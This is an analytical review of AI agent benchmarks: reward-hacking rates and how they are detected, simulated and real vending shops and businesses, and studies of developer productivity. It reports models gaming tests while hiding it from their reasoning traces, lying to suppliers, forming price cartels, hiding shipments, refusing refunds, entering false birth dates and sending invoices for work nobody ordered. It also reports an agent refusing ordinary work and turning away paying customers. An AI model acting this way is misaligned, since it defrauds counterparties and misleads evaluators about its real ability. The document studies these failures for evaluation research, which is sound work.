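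In half the runs, the instructions warned against leaked data, duplicates and overlapping sources. The warning lowered the average rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by about eight points. In another test, the researchers asked agents to judge whether each experiment was valid as they logged it. The rate was 56.3% with this reflection and 55.6% without it, but the comparison involved only 134 runs, so reflection could still lower or raise the rate by up to about 16 points. In an earlier trial, telling the agent to log its experiments seemed to stop the cheating, but each group had only three runs.

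The 57.1% needs careful interpretation because the judges' instructions counted a program as reward hacking even when ordinary optimisation had led it to fit the public data, which many people would call overfitting. Without the warning, agents were told that the goal was to get the best public score, so they arguably did as asked. The 54.0% with the warning is harder to excuse. The agents' own commentary also makes their behaviour harder to excuse. In runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven agents nearly always showed some awareness of the shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned the shortcut's validity in about a third of such runs but still submitted the result.

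But the judges let some rule-breaking pass. Agents working on the coin-flip task often used the forbidden test answers to compare candidate programs, and the judges didn't count this as a violation if the final program showed no benefit from it.

### Open to exploitation, or exploited?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, an automatic auditing tool that got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. This shows that those benchmarks can be cheated, but it doesn't prove that agents cheated to get their published scores or that those scores are worthless. BenchJack was set up to find ways to cheat, whereas an ordinary agent is asked to solve the task and often can.

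In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched the records of ordinary runs for cheating at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, they found that cheating had produced the solution in seven of roughly 2,500 runs, or about 0.3%. Five of the seven came from one model, o4-mini, and would have raised its score by about one percentage point. On an internal benchmark that tests attacks on vulnerable servers, the share was 4.8%, because several models had found the same loopholes in particular tasks. CAISI notes that its search may have missed some cases, and that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes.

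*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a later study by the British government's AI security institute (AISI), counts attempts to cheat on simulated hacking tasks. All five models tested sometimes broke the rules. The rates ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's staff read the records before publishing any capability score, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in the results.

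| Source | Runs counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Frontier Science | Passing runs with a misleading score | 67.0% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Runs with a planted shortcut, judged to be reward hacking | 57.1% |
| *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, SWE-bench Verified | Flagged runs among those already under suspicion | 21.7% |
| AISI | All runs with an attempt to cheat, by model | 7.8% to 14.1% |
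| Hamin and Edelman, SWE-bench Verified | All runs solved by cheating | about 0.3% |

The table can't show whether cheating has become more common, because both the models and the methods differ. But the two figures for SWE-bench Verified show that quoting either without saying which runs it covers would be misleading.

Shortcuts have inflated some reported scores. Wang and colleagues mention IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the original fixes. If it would otherwise have failed all of those tasks, its score should have been about 61%.

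How cheating was scored mattered even more when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours if the runs with cheating count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR normally counts them as failures, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, which puts the model about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

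Neither choice is right, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly, and the run doesn't show which. The higher figure also goes far beyond the evidence, since the longest tasks take a person about a day. METR considers neither number a reliable measure of what the model can do.

It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more, although the 2022 experiments might suggest it. AISI saw no clear trend among its five models and thinks the details of training matter a lot. NIST, the US standards institute that CAISI belongs to, cites a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. But the researchers had made the tasks impossible to solve honestly, so a model could score only by cheating.

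### Checklists

Shortcuts are easiest to remove before anyone has run an agent. Wang and colleagues offer benchmark designers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can reach the grader or the answers. But someone has to go through it again for every new benchmark and every revision, and because the list is drawn from past incidents, it may miss a new kind of flaw.

The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, spent an average of three hours of human review on each task, according to jonathanpgabor in *Every Benchmark is Broken*. They also used an agent to attack the tasks. Yet Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, later found defects in 28 of them. Fixing these raised scores by up to 12 points, so many of the defects had evidently caused correct work to be marked as failed. The ranking of the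 19 agents hardly changed (Spearman coefficient 0.958).

### Reading the record of a run

A record of an agent's actions can show whether it used a shortcut, which inspecting the benchmark cannot. Terminal-Bench's developers have adopted this approach for their public ranking. Their *Leaderboard integrity update* announces that an agent will judge every passing run in a submission and that submitters can challenge its findings. The update distinguishes reward hacking by an agent from cheating by submitters, such as giving the agent information about particular tasks.

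Checking runs for cheating takes people a long time, and models do it unreliably. On 53 runs that people had labelled by hand, HackDetect found 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. Asking the agent is no substitute, since the models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 usually wrote no reasoning for that step.

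Some shortcuts look like good work. If an agent's program relies on a predictable pattern in how the test data were made, a reviewer who doesn't know about the pattern sees only a clever program. In the HackDetect audit, 86% of the 352 misleading runs involved an answer available from public sources, the kind of shortcut the researchers rate as easiest to detect. The other kinds may be rarer, or the judge may have missed more of them.

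Reviewers do better when they know the correct solution. NIST therefore suggests that benchmark developers distribute machine-readable solutions, but perhaps only on request, since models may be trained on published solutions, or agents may find them during a test.

### Grading again

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, apply four checks to recorded passes. They re-run the benchmark's own grader on the saved output, use the record of the run to trace where the answer came from, compare the agent's final report with what happened, and run the agent five times to see whether the result is stable. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes satisfied all four checks. On a later version of Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 did.

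| Model on Terminal-Bench | Recorded passes | Passes that survived all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 2 |

The models rank in nearly the same order in both columns, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.9, but five models are too few to support a strong conclusion.

An agent can lose a pass without cheating. The most common problem on Terminal-Bench was instability, which affected 68 of the 180. An honest agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will pass five times in a row only 59% of the time. Its score for the task should be 90%, but under these rules its pass has about a two in five chance of being thrown out.

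Tracing answers comes closer to detecting reward hacking. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol had no traceable working behind 10 of its 21 recorded passes, compared with 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5. Sediqin and colleagues checked the GPT-5.6 Sol cases by hand and agreed with all of them, but they note that missing working doesn't prove an intention to cheat. When they tested the method by planting answers in clean runs, it caught 36 of the 38 answers with no working behind them, but only 2 of the 45 that were better disguised.

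Regrading a saved output costs little because the agent doesn't have to run again. On Agents' Last Exam, regrading found two to nine recorded passes per model that the benchmark's own grader did not confirm. But it wasn't possible for 11 of the 108 tasks, and it repeats any mistake built into the grader. Checking whether results are stable means paying to run every task five times, and the answer can still be uncertain. In two separate rounds of repeats with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25% of tasks were unstable in one and 46% in the other.

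## Running a shop: simulated profit and real profit

Many disputes about agent benchmarks are about whether an agent deserved its passes. A simulated shop can be scored by its bank balance, which seems to leave less to dispute because real shopkeepers also want to make money. But the money comes from simulated customers, and an agent that sells well to them may fail with real ones. Agents have now run both simulated and real shops, so the results can be roughly compared.

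### One vending machine and $500

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built the best-known simulated shop. Its founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), describe it in *Vending-Bench*.

The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs it a daily fee of $2. It searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers to ask what they sell. If a wholesaler really exists, GPT-4o writes its reply, using facts about it from the web. The agent orders by email, and the goods reach its storeroom a few days later. A second AI model plays a human helper who fills the machine, collects the cash and sets prices as instructed. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

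A formula simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a normal price, the number sold per day at that price, and the price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. Suppose a drink normally sells 8 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of 1.5. If the agent charges $2.50, which is 25% more, sales fall by 1.5 × 25%, or 37.5%, to 5 cans. If each can costs $1, the daily profit falls from $8 to $7.50. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, adds random noise, and caps the result at the number of cans in the machine.

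The final score is the agent's net worth, which counts its cash, the coins still in the machine, and any unsold goods, valued at the price it paid for them.

### Large differences between runs

Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times. One person also did the task for five hours, using the same tools through a chat window.

| Shopkeeper | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
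| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Four of the nine models ended with less on average than the $500 they started with, partly because even an idle agent has to pay the daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in its worst one. An owner with one machine gets only one run, so the average alone would be a poor basis for choosing the model.

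Failures usually began with a small misunderstanding. The agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date, although the goods might not arrive until later that day. When the helper reported an error, the agent drew the wrong conclusion instead of waiting. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

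Running out of memory does not seem to explain why the agents stopped selling. Most models kept selling for some time after their memory was full, and across the nine models the day it filled had almost no correlation with the day sales stopped (0.17).

### Version 2 and its leaderboard

Andon Labs also runs real vending machines, and it used what it learned from them to revise the test. In *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal, and even the honest ones expect to bargain. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. A run lasts a simulated year and is scored only on the final bank balance. Unsold stock no longer counts, which is sensible because the old rule gave full value to goods that nobody would ever buy.

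The leaderboard in late September 2026 listed these averages over five runs, with a ± figure for the spread.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead is larger than its own spread and Opus 5's combined. The $245 gap between second and third place is small compared with either model's spread, so another five runs could easily reverse their order.

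The balance doesn't include the cost of running the agent. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs. Each Sol run cost $104 in model fees, compared with $810 for GPT-6 Astra. Subtracting these fees cuts Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380.

Contamination normally raises a score, but it may have lowered that of a later entry, Claude Fable 5.2. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Andon Labs reported in November that the model had recognised the simulation. It recalled from the 2025 paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. If recognising the simulation caused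 the timid trading, which isn't certain, the score partly measures how the model behaves when it treats its situation as unreal.

### Lying to suppliers

Some of the highest balances include money the agents got by lying. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda, and the supplier had refused to sell it for $1.00. Claude then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes, and it refused most customers'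 refunds.

Saving 35 cents by lying raises the final balance as much as saving 35 cents by honest bargaining. The simulation might even favour lying, because its wholesalers don't share information with each other or sue. Refusing refunds also seems not to hurt sales, since Andon Labs doesn't list reputation among the influences on them. But dishonesty wasn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra led the table and never lied in the runs Andon Labs examined.

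In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers. They can trade with each other and agree to keep prices high. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (Miranda, 2026) reports that it also betrayed other agents to make more money. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 earned less in the solo test, so a buyer comparing only the balances would have preferred Opus 5.

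### A simulator fitted to real sales

Vending-Bench's demand figures come from GPT-4o. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its simulated customers on six months of sales at 99 real machines, a total of 220,128 items. An agent runs 20 simulated machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The machines share a warehouse, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan.

The researchers tested the simulated customers by fitting the model to the earlier records only and having it predict sales at 67 machines over the last eight weeks. Predicted total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure. For individual machines in individual weeks, the errors added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated each machine's average from the previous four weeks. The simulator therefore predicts total sales very accurately, but it predicts one machine's weekly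 sales only moderately better than this simple forecast.

This check did not cover how demand responds to prices. The researchers chose the elasticities and profit margins themselves, so a score for pricing well still depends on their assumptions. Nobody ran the agents on the real machines either.

AutoVend also includes a baseline program that restocks by a standard inventory formula and adjusts prices by trial. The program finished with about 211,000 yuan, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting 40,000, so without the baseline every agent would have looked competent.

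### A fridge in Anthropic's office

A few months after the first Vending-Bench paper, Anthropic and Andon Labs reported on a real version in *Project Vend*. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

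The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. After one employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, others wanted one too, and Claudius bought many cubes and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

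Claudius also had an episode much like the one with the FBI. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, claimed that it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer, and sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff. This kind of failure had already appeared in the simulation, but the discounts had not, because the simulated customers were represented by a formula and couldn't ask for them.

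In December 2025 Anthropic published a second report, *Project Vend* (2025), on the following months. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran the shop, which grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and had software for tracking customers. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure of checking costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

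Adding a second agent as chief executive was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also had the same weaknesses as Claudius, because both ran on the same underlying model.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions changed too. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have helped the shop even if the agent hadn't improved. People still approved every purchase, stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from awkward deals. Claudius was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below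 California's minimum wage.

### A newsroom, a market and a café

Anthropic's staff had grown used to the shop, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters try the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters found several ways to get free goods. Futurism describes what appears to be the same machine, which started with $1,000 and ruined itself financially by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Simulated customers decide whether to buy a drink but never suggest that the machine stock something unsuitable, such as a games console.

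The office experiment led Andon Labs to open AI-run stores and cafés within a year, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. They include the Andon Market shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs signed the café's lease and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is a favourable report from two weeks later.

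Two weeks is too short a time to judge a café. Many people will visit an AI-run café once out of curiosity, and a café that is busy when it opens can still lose money after rent, wages and waste. A better test would be whether customers return after the novelty wears off and whether revenue covers the lease.

It is also easier for people to closely watch a few experimental businesses than many ordinary ones. Andon Labs explained in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its network of vending machines was small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand. An owner who hires an agent to save on management would probably not want to do that checking.

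### What was missing from the simulated shop

The hard bargaining in Vending-Bench is mainly with suppliers. Its simulated customers can now complain and ask for refunds, but daily sales still come from a formula. The customers in Anthropic's office argued, joked, claimed authority they didn't have and asked for special treatment for months. An agent that is too eager to please might therefore score well in the simulation but give away the stock in a real office.

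The simulated helper is also easier to manage than real staff. It moves goods and sets prices when told to, and it never needs a wage, a rota or a lawful contract. Claudius's offer to the security guard suggests that it would have had trouble employing people, but the vending simulation did not test this.

Choosing what to sell is also simpler in the simulation. GPT-4o estimates each product's base sales, and it can make a reasonable guess for crisps and cola. It would have had much more trouble guessing how many office workers want a tungsten cube, how long the fashion will last, or that free drinks in a nearby fridge make a $3 drink unattractive.

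Most of all, a vending machine already has customers, because it stands where people walk past and can see what it sells. A new business has to find its customers, and Andon Labs' latest test shows how hard this is for current agents.

### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), published on 5 December 2026, tests whether agents can invent a business and make a profit with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could not use human help or contact strangers to sell to them. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and offer something that a customer couldn't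 get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

All fifteen lost money. The table ranks the models by average profit. The last column shows what each model spent, which is its revenue plus its losses.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Average spending per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $342 |
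| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $282 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service for the businesses it ran, and it asked for human help 21 times. It interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay. Andon Labs says Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the model reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

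Fable made nearly all the sales. Its four energy reports for builders brought in $316, and two orders for same-day funeral programmes brought in $338. The funeral business had the highest revenue of the fifteen businesses but also the largest loss, $503, so it spent about $840 of its $1,000. Four of Fable's other customers bought a Santa service.

Neon worked most independently and completed tasks that the other two passed to a human. But it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. As in Vending-Bench, neither choice affected the score directly.

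The ranking is uncertain because losses varied widely. Fable's five businesses lost between $95 and $503, and Astra's lost between $18 and $254. The $54 difference between Fable's average and Neon's could easily be luck, and Astra's $113 lead over Fable isn't much larger than its standard error of about $88. Only Astra's lead over Neon is clearly distinguishable from chance.

### When doing nothing wins

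An agent that left all five accounts untouched would have lost nothing and beaten all three models. Scoring by real profit over a short period can penalise the spending that a new business needs. Suppose an agent spends $200 on a website and advertising in the first three days without selling anything, then makes a profit of $10 a day. After 77 hours it is about $200 behind an agent that did nothing, but it catches up around day 23 and is more than $3,400 ahead after a year.

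Vending-Bench 2 avoids this problem by charging agents $2 a day for a simulated year. An idle agent runs out of money after 250 days and goes bankrupt before the year ends. A fee may also affect how an agent behaves. When Backlund and Petersson removed the fee for GPT-4o mini, sales didn't rise, and the model seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

Nobody knows whether Fable's businesses would have recovered their costs. All twelve sales in the test came through Google's advertisements, and 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's led to a purchase, compared with roughly 4% for a typical human-run business. Fable's eleven sales therefore came from about 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought about 26 sales and, at the same average price, about $1,640. The five businesses spent $1,711 in total, so they would have nearly broken even, before the cost of filling the extra orders. This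 fits Andon Labs' conclusion that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. But the losses exclude the cost of running the models, which could be substantial.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they spent about $360 on real purchases, while running the models cost much more, about $2,800. Apart from $5 that one agent paid itself, they had no revenue. Almost every agent put itself to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one for over 40 hours in a row.

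Other agents took actions that a profit score might have rewarded. When its emails hit a sending limit, an agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent 50 invoices to strangers for work they hadn't ordered, totaling $12,350. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. If a few recipients had paid by mistake, the agent would have won the contest easily. Andon Labs' ban on contacting strangers rules out this tactic, but only because someone anticipated it.

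### Why there is no correlation to calculate

In the robot studies, the same controllers attempted the same task in simulation and in reality, so researchers could calculate how well simulated scores predicted real ones. The shop tests have no such matched results. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the office fridge in 2025, and the models with published balances above $10,000 in Vending-Bench 2 came later. Running a vending machine, a café and a business that sells funeral programmes also takes different skills. The real tests lasted from one day to several months, while the simulated ones covered a year, and human help ranged from daily rescue to almost none.

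MMM-Bench and the vending leaderboard have hardly any models in common either. Fable 5.2 took part in both, coming twelfth on the leaderboard and second of three in MMM-Bench. GPT-6 Astra led the September leaderboard and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, won MMM-Bench, but for nearly opposite reasons. According to Andon Labs, the best agents in Vending-Bench 2 work steadily all year and find good prices, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra won MMM-Bench by hardly trading. Even if all three models in MMM-Bench had simulated scores, three would be too few to measure rank agreement.

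The comparison is more informative about the level of profit. Several models multiply their money by twenty or more in the simulated year, while all fifteen real businesses lost money in their first three days. GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged a balance of $9,619 in the simulation, also ran a real phone app for 24 hours in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. The app gained five users and no new revenue, and the agent's funds fell from $350 to $250.50. A day is far too short to compare with a year, but the simulated balance is not a reliable forecast of real earnings.

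More encouragingly, simulated balances have risen a lot since 2025, and the office shop went from losing money to mostly avoiding losses. Better models probably contributed to both, but because Anthropic changed so much else at the same time, we can't tell from the shop how much real profit a higher simulated score would bring.

Most of this evidence comes from one company, Andon Labs. It designs the simulations and ran or helped to run most of the real shops, and the MMM-Bench businesses operated on Pion, its platform for autonomous companies. It therefore knows both the simulated and the real shops in detail, which has made Vending-Bench 2 more realistic. But it has a commercial interest in agents that run businesses, and it chooses which tests to run and which episodes to describe. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page copies its scores from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it isn't an independent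 check. The losses in MMM-Bench don't make Pion look good, though, and Bottleneck Labs, working separately, also found that agents couldn't make sales in a few days.

Vending machines would allow a proper paired test of simulated and real profit. Several models could each run a similar real machine for a few months, with the same tools and the same rules for human help, while copies of them ran a simulation fitted to those machines' past sales. The models would need to swap locations, because a machine beside a busy lift might outsell one in a basement whichever model ran it. This would take much longer than testing a robot by driving it across a room, but it could show whether the agent with the higher simulated balance also makes more money from real customers.

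## Paid work: test scores beside measured effects on developers and freelance projects

Nobody has yet run the same agents in matched simulated and real shops. Studies of computer work have come closer to measuring what an employer wants to know. METR has timed programmers working with and without AI, and other groups have had people judge whether an agent's work would satisfy a client.

### Slower with AI in early 2025

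Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe METR's first experiment, with sixteen open-source developers. On average they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, task by task, whether they could use it. If they could, they were free to choose any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was:

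change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Listing the tasks before the coin flip matters because AI can lead people to write longer code or split one job into several pull requests. That would look like higher productivity in a study that counted lines or pull requests.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

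The developers predicted quite well which tasks would take longer, but not how AI would affect the time they took. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. METR (2025) considers the finding that people misjudge their own speed-up more reliable than the finding that AI slowed them down.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects well, which left less for an assistant to add. Becker and colleagues think people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code could have gained a lot.

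### The tasks missing from the second experiment

In August 2025, METR began the experiment again with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February report on more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are speedups, unlike the early 2025 result, but both intervals include no effect.

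METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. People who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

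If developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, an experiment can miss almost all of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the experiment finds no saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis that tries to account for the missing tasks, puts the speed-up at about 20%, compared with 6% in the data overall. However, it deliberately uses assumptions that favour high speed-ups and doesn't present the 20% as a best guess.

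Surveys are cheaper than measuring AI's effects directly, and they produce larger estimates. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Both can be true if people use AI for tasks that would not have been worth the time without it. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a working week. That is forty times as fast, but the value gained is less than a week's work if the dashboard was not worth a week to begin with.

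Even the lower figures may be unreliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed before, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents also thought that in March 2025 AI was already multiplying the value of their work by 1.3, yet the first experiment measured a slowdown at about that time, though in different people.

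### Why finishing tasks alone and saving time are different quantities

In automatically scored tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, but developers with access to the model took longer to do their work. These results are compatible because the tests measure how often the agent succeeds alone, whereas a developer's speed also depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work and what happens when the agent fails.

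Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, give a formula for the simplest way of working. A person tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time to do the task by hand, and *w* the model's win rate against a human expert. On the benchmark's tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, only 11% less than working by hand. For GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, the expected time is about 464 minutes, 15% more than by hand.

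The model saves time only when *w* exceeds (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 28% here. The threshold is higher for a developer who knows the code well, because *H* is short but the AI's code still needs a careful reading, so a capable model can slow an expert down.

The formula assumes that people throw away failed attempts, but they can often repair them. METR's staff estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 15 software tasks, most of which had failed the tests, needed an average of 42 more minutes of work to be mergeable. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per task across the full set, so an attempt would save time if a person could understand it in about half an hour. The formula also leaves out the harm from mistakes that nobody notices, which would reduce the benefit of using AI. When experts looked again at comparisons GPT-5 had lost to human work, they most often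 called its work acceptable but weaker, and they called about 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can deliver a complete commissioned job. To build it, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and paid them an average of $41 per project for samples of past work. Each sample included the brief, the input files and the finished product. They added some projects from other sources and kept 240 after several rounds of checking. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633, though half had cost $200 or less. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features. All but ten of the projects are private, which limits contamination.

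Three people, rather than a program, grade the agent's work. They compare it with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned job. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly all of it. The figure shows that most of the work was plainly bad, but it doesn't show whether judges would agree about borderline work. Mazeika and colleagues re-checked every deliverable marked as a success, and they expect agreement to fall as agents improve.

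When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects (six), and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 0.8% (two). Agents delivered corrupt files, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch, and an eight-second video instead of the eight-minute one the client wanted.

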